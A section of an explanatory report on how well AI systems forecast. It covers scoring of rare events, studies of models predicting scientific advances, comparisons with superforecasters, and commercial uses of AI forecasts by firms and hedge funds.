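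Some errors in long-range forecasts can be detected before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for probabilities of related events in stock returns and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial contradictions, which irrelevant details in the prompt could make ten times worse. A ministry could run the same kind of check today on forecasts for 2036, although forecasts that passed could still be inaccurate.

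### Rare events

A Brier score hardly distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast. The scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001 if the event does not happen, and 0.980 and 0.998 if it does. When the true probability is 1%, the 1% forecast's expected score is better by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081.

The difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance can change a decision. For a disaster that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million at 1% and $10 million at 0.1%. If expected cost is the only concern, a $50 million precaution that fully prevents the disaster is worth buying only at the higher probability.

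Suppose two forecasters answer 100 independent questions about events that each have a 1% chance of happening. One always forecasts 1%, which is correct, and the other always forecasts 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 2,000 questions. Metaculus' logarithmic score penalizes the 0.1% forecast much more when an event happens, but the lead would still take about 1,100 questions to reach that level.

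Simulations can produce more of the unusual outcomes that are rare in history. Lee and colleagues describe an analysis of forecasts for treasuries in the game Freeciv, in which models estimated a low value that each treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, treasuries fell below that value about half the time. A 10% event is not very rare, so errors on 1% events could be larger still.

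### Scientific advances

A company that funds research wants to know which advances are likely and when to expect them. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on several kinds of question based on 4,760 advances published from January 2024 to March 2026.

When GPT-5.4 had to choose which technical approach would produce an advance, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to predict whether an advance would happen, it was right only 49% of the time, and the six models tested ranged from 45% to 53%. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average. Letting models search for information from before their training cutoffs improved the results but did not remove the weakness.

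The questions about whether an advance would happen were unusual, which may explain much of the poor result. Wu and colleagues started from findings that researchers had already published, then altered some of them to create questions with the answer No. One question asked whether a study would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening side effects. GPT-5.4 answered No because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date. That reasoning is sensible for a finding chosen in advance, but less so for a question based on published results.

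GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on findings published before its training data ended, so its low score is not specific to later findings. The late date estimates may be partly due to selection. If an advance is equally likely in each of the next ten years, a good median estimate is five years away. That estimate will look much too late in a dataset that contains only advances from the first two years.

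The study compared people with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so it does not show how people compare with current AI. The six models were also general-purpose, without the scaffolds that specialized forecasting companies build.

Progress in AI has surprised both people and bots. Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, that year. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably matched that score by July.

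These misses may come from one large mistake about AI that affected many related questions, in which case future forecasts could be better. Or past rates of progress may be a poor guide in this field. Telling a bot to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress does not seem to help. Experts at the institute said the bot then raises all its estimates without working out what those views imply.

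### Will general skill carry over?

Better models may gradually close these gaps, since a ministry's question still requires a forecaster to find evidence, compare past cases and weigh reasons. The Freeciv results give this some support. Models that did well on ForecastBench's dataset questions also tended to do well in the game, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models. The correlation was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead, but it fell to 0.17 at 150 turns before rising again. Short-range accuracy may therefore be an unreliable guide to which model is best at longer range.

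Accuracy also depends on the topic. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts on some topics and worsened them on others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumors or recent events, or drifted from the question's definitions. A tournament's average score across topics can hide these weaknesses.

Good Judgment argues that its clients' questions differ in kind from tournament questions because they concern new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and subjects with little data. Warren Hatch, who runs the company, told the New York Times that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. But human forecasters also learn from the past, and a language model can look for comparable cases as they do. Good Judgment has not published its own small comparison of AI and superforecasters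 on client work.

There is little evidence that human skill carries over either. Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments, and the study that found them unusually accurate at long range tested forecasts only 300 days ahead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. In a Freeciv pilot, ten members of the public answered 24 questions, and their combined forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

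A ministry therefore can't assume that hiring superforecasters solves the problem. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest to ForecastBench's single rounds, with questions from real decision-makers over short and long periods. Such a contest would test the disagreement directly, at least for questions that resolve within a few years.

### Who uses AI forecasts?

Most accounts of AI forecasts being used in real decisions come from the companies that sell the forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. For both examples, the newspaper gives no accuracy score and identifies no decision that the forecasts changed. One of Mantic's investors told Reuters that some companies and government agencies had already integrated Mantic's AI, according to CNA's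 *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). Mantic declined to name its customers.

Mantic also points to Colombia's presidential election, where it gave the eventual winner about a 40% chance when the consensus was roughly 30%. This is weak evidence, because the company picked the example and a candidate with a true 30% chance wins three times in ten. Mantic's second place in the Metaculus Cup is better evidence of skill, since Metaculus scored the forecasts, but the Cup did not test its work for clients.

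A case study by a FutureSearch employee describes how a grant-maker could compare the effects of giving an applicant no funding, partial funding or full funding. Good Judgment uses AI to help write questions and reports, but always keeps people involved in client work.

Hedge funds have been among the quickest buyers, because they can test a forecast by trading on it. The best-known profit is still the $1.94 million that Preseen's founder made on Kalshi, starting with $35. In fair betting without fees, someone with no skill has at most a one in 55,000 chance of doing this. If a million people each started with $35 and aimed for the same total, as many as 18 could succeed by luck. Few traders take such risks, so skill probably contributed, but the profit is not conclusive evidence of it.

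Another founder told Astral Codex Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by general market movements. The blogger believes the founders but acknowledges this result could be luck, and he cites no independent audit.

Trading profits also depend on speed and effort. A bot can examine hundreds of markets a week and bet before other traders correct a mistaken price, even if a good human forecaster would have reached the same probability with a few hours' work. The Kalshi trader said he could not repeat his return because his AI had already made most of the easy profits. Gemini 3.8 Flash made no significant profit in Tao and colleagues' trading test, but it used a much simpler scaffold.
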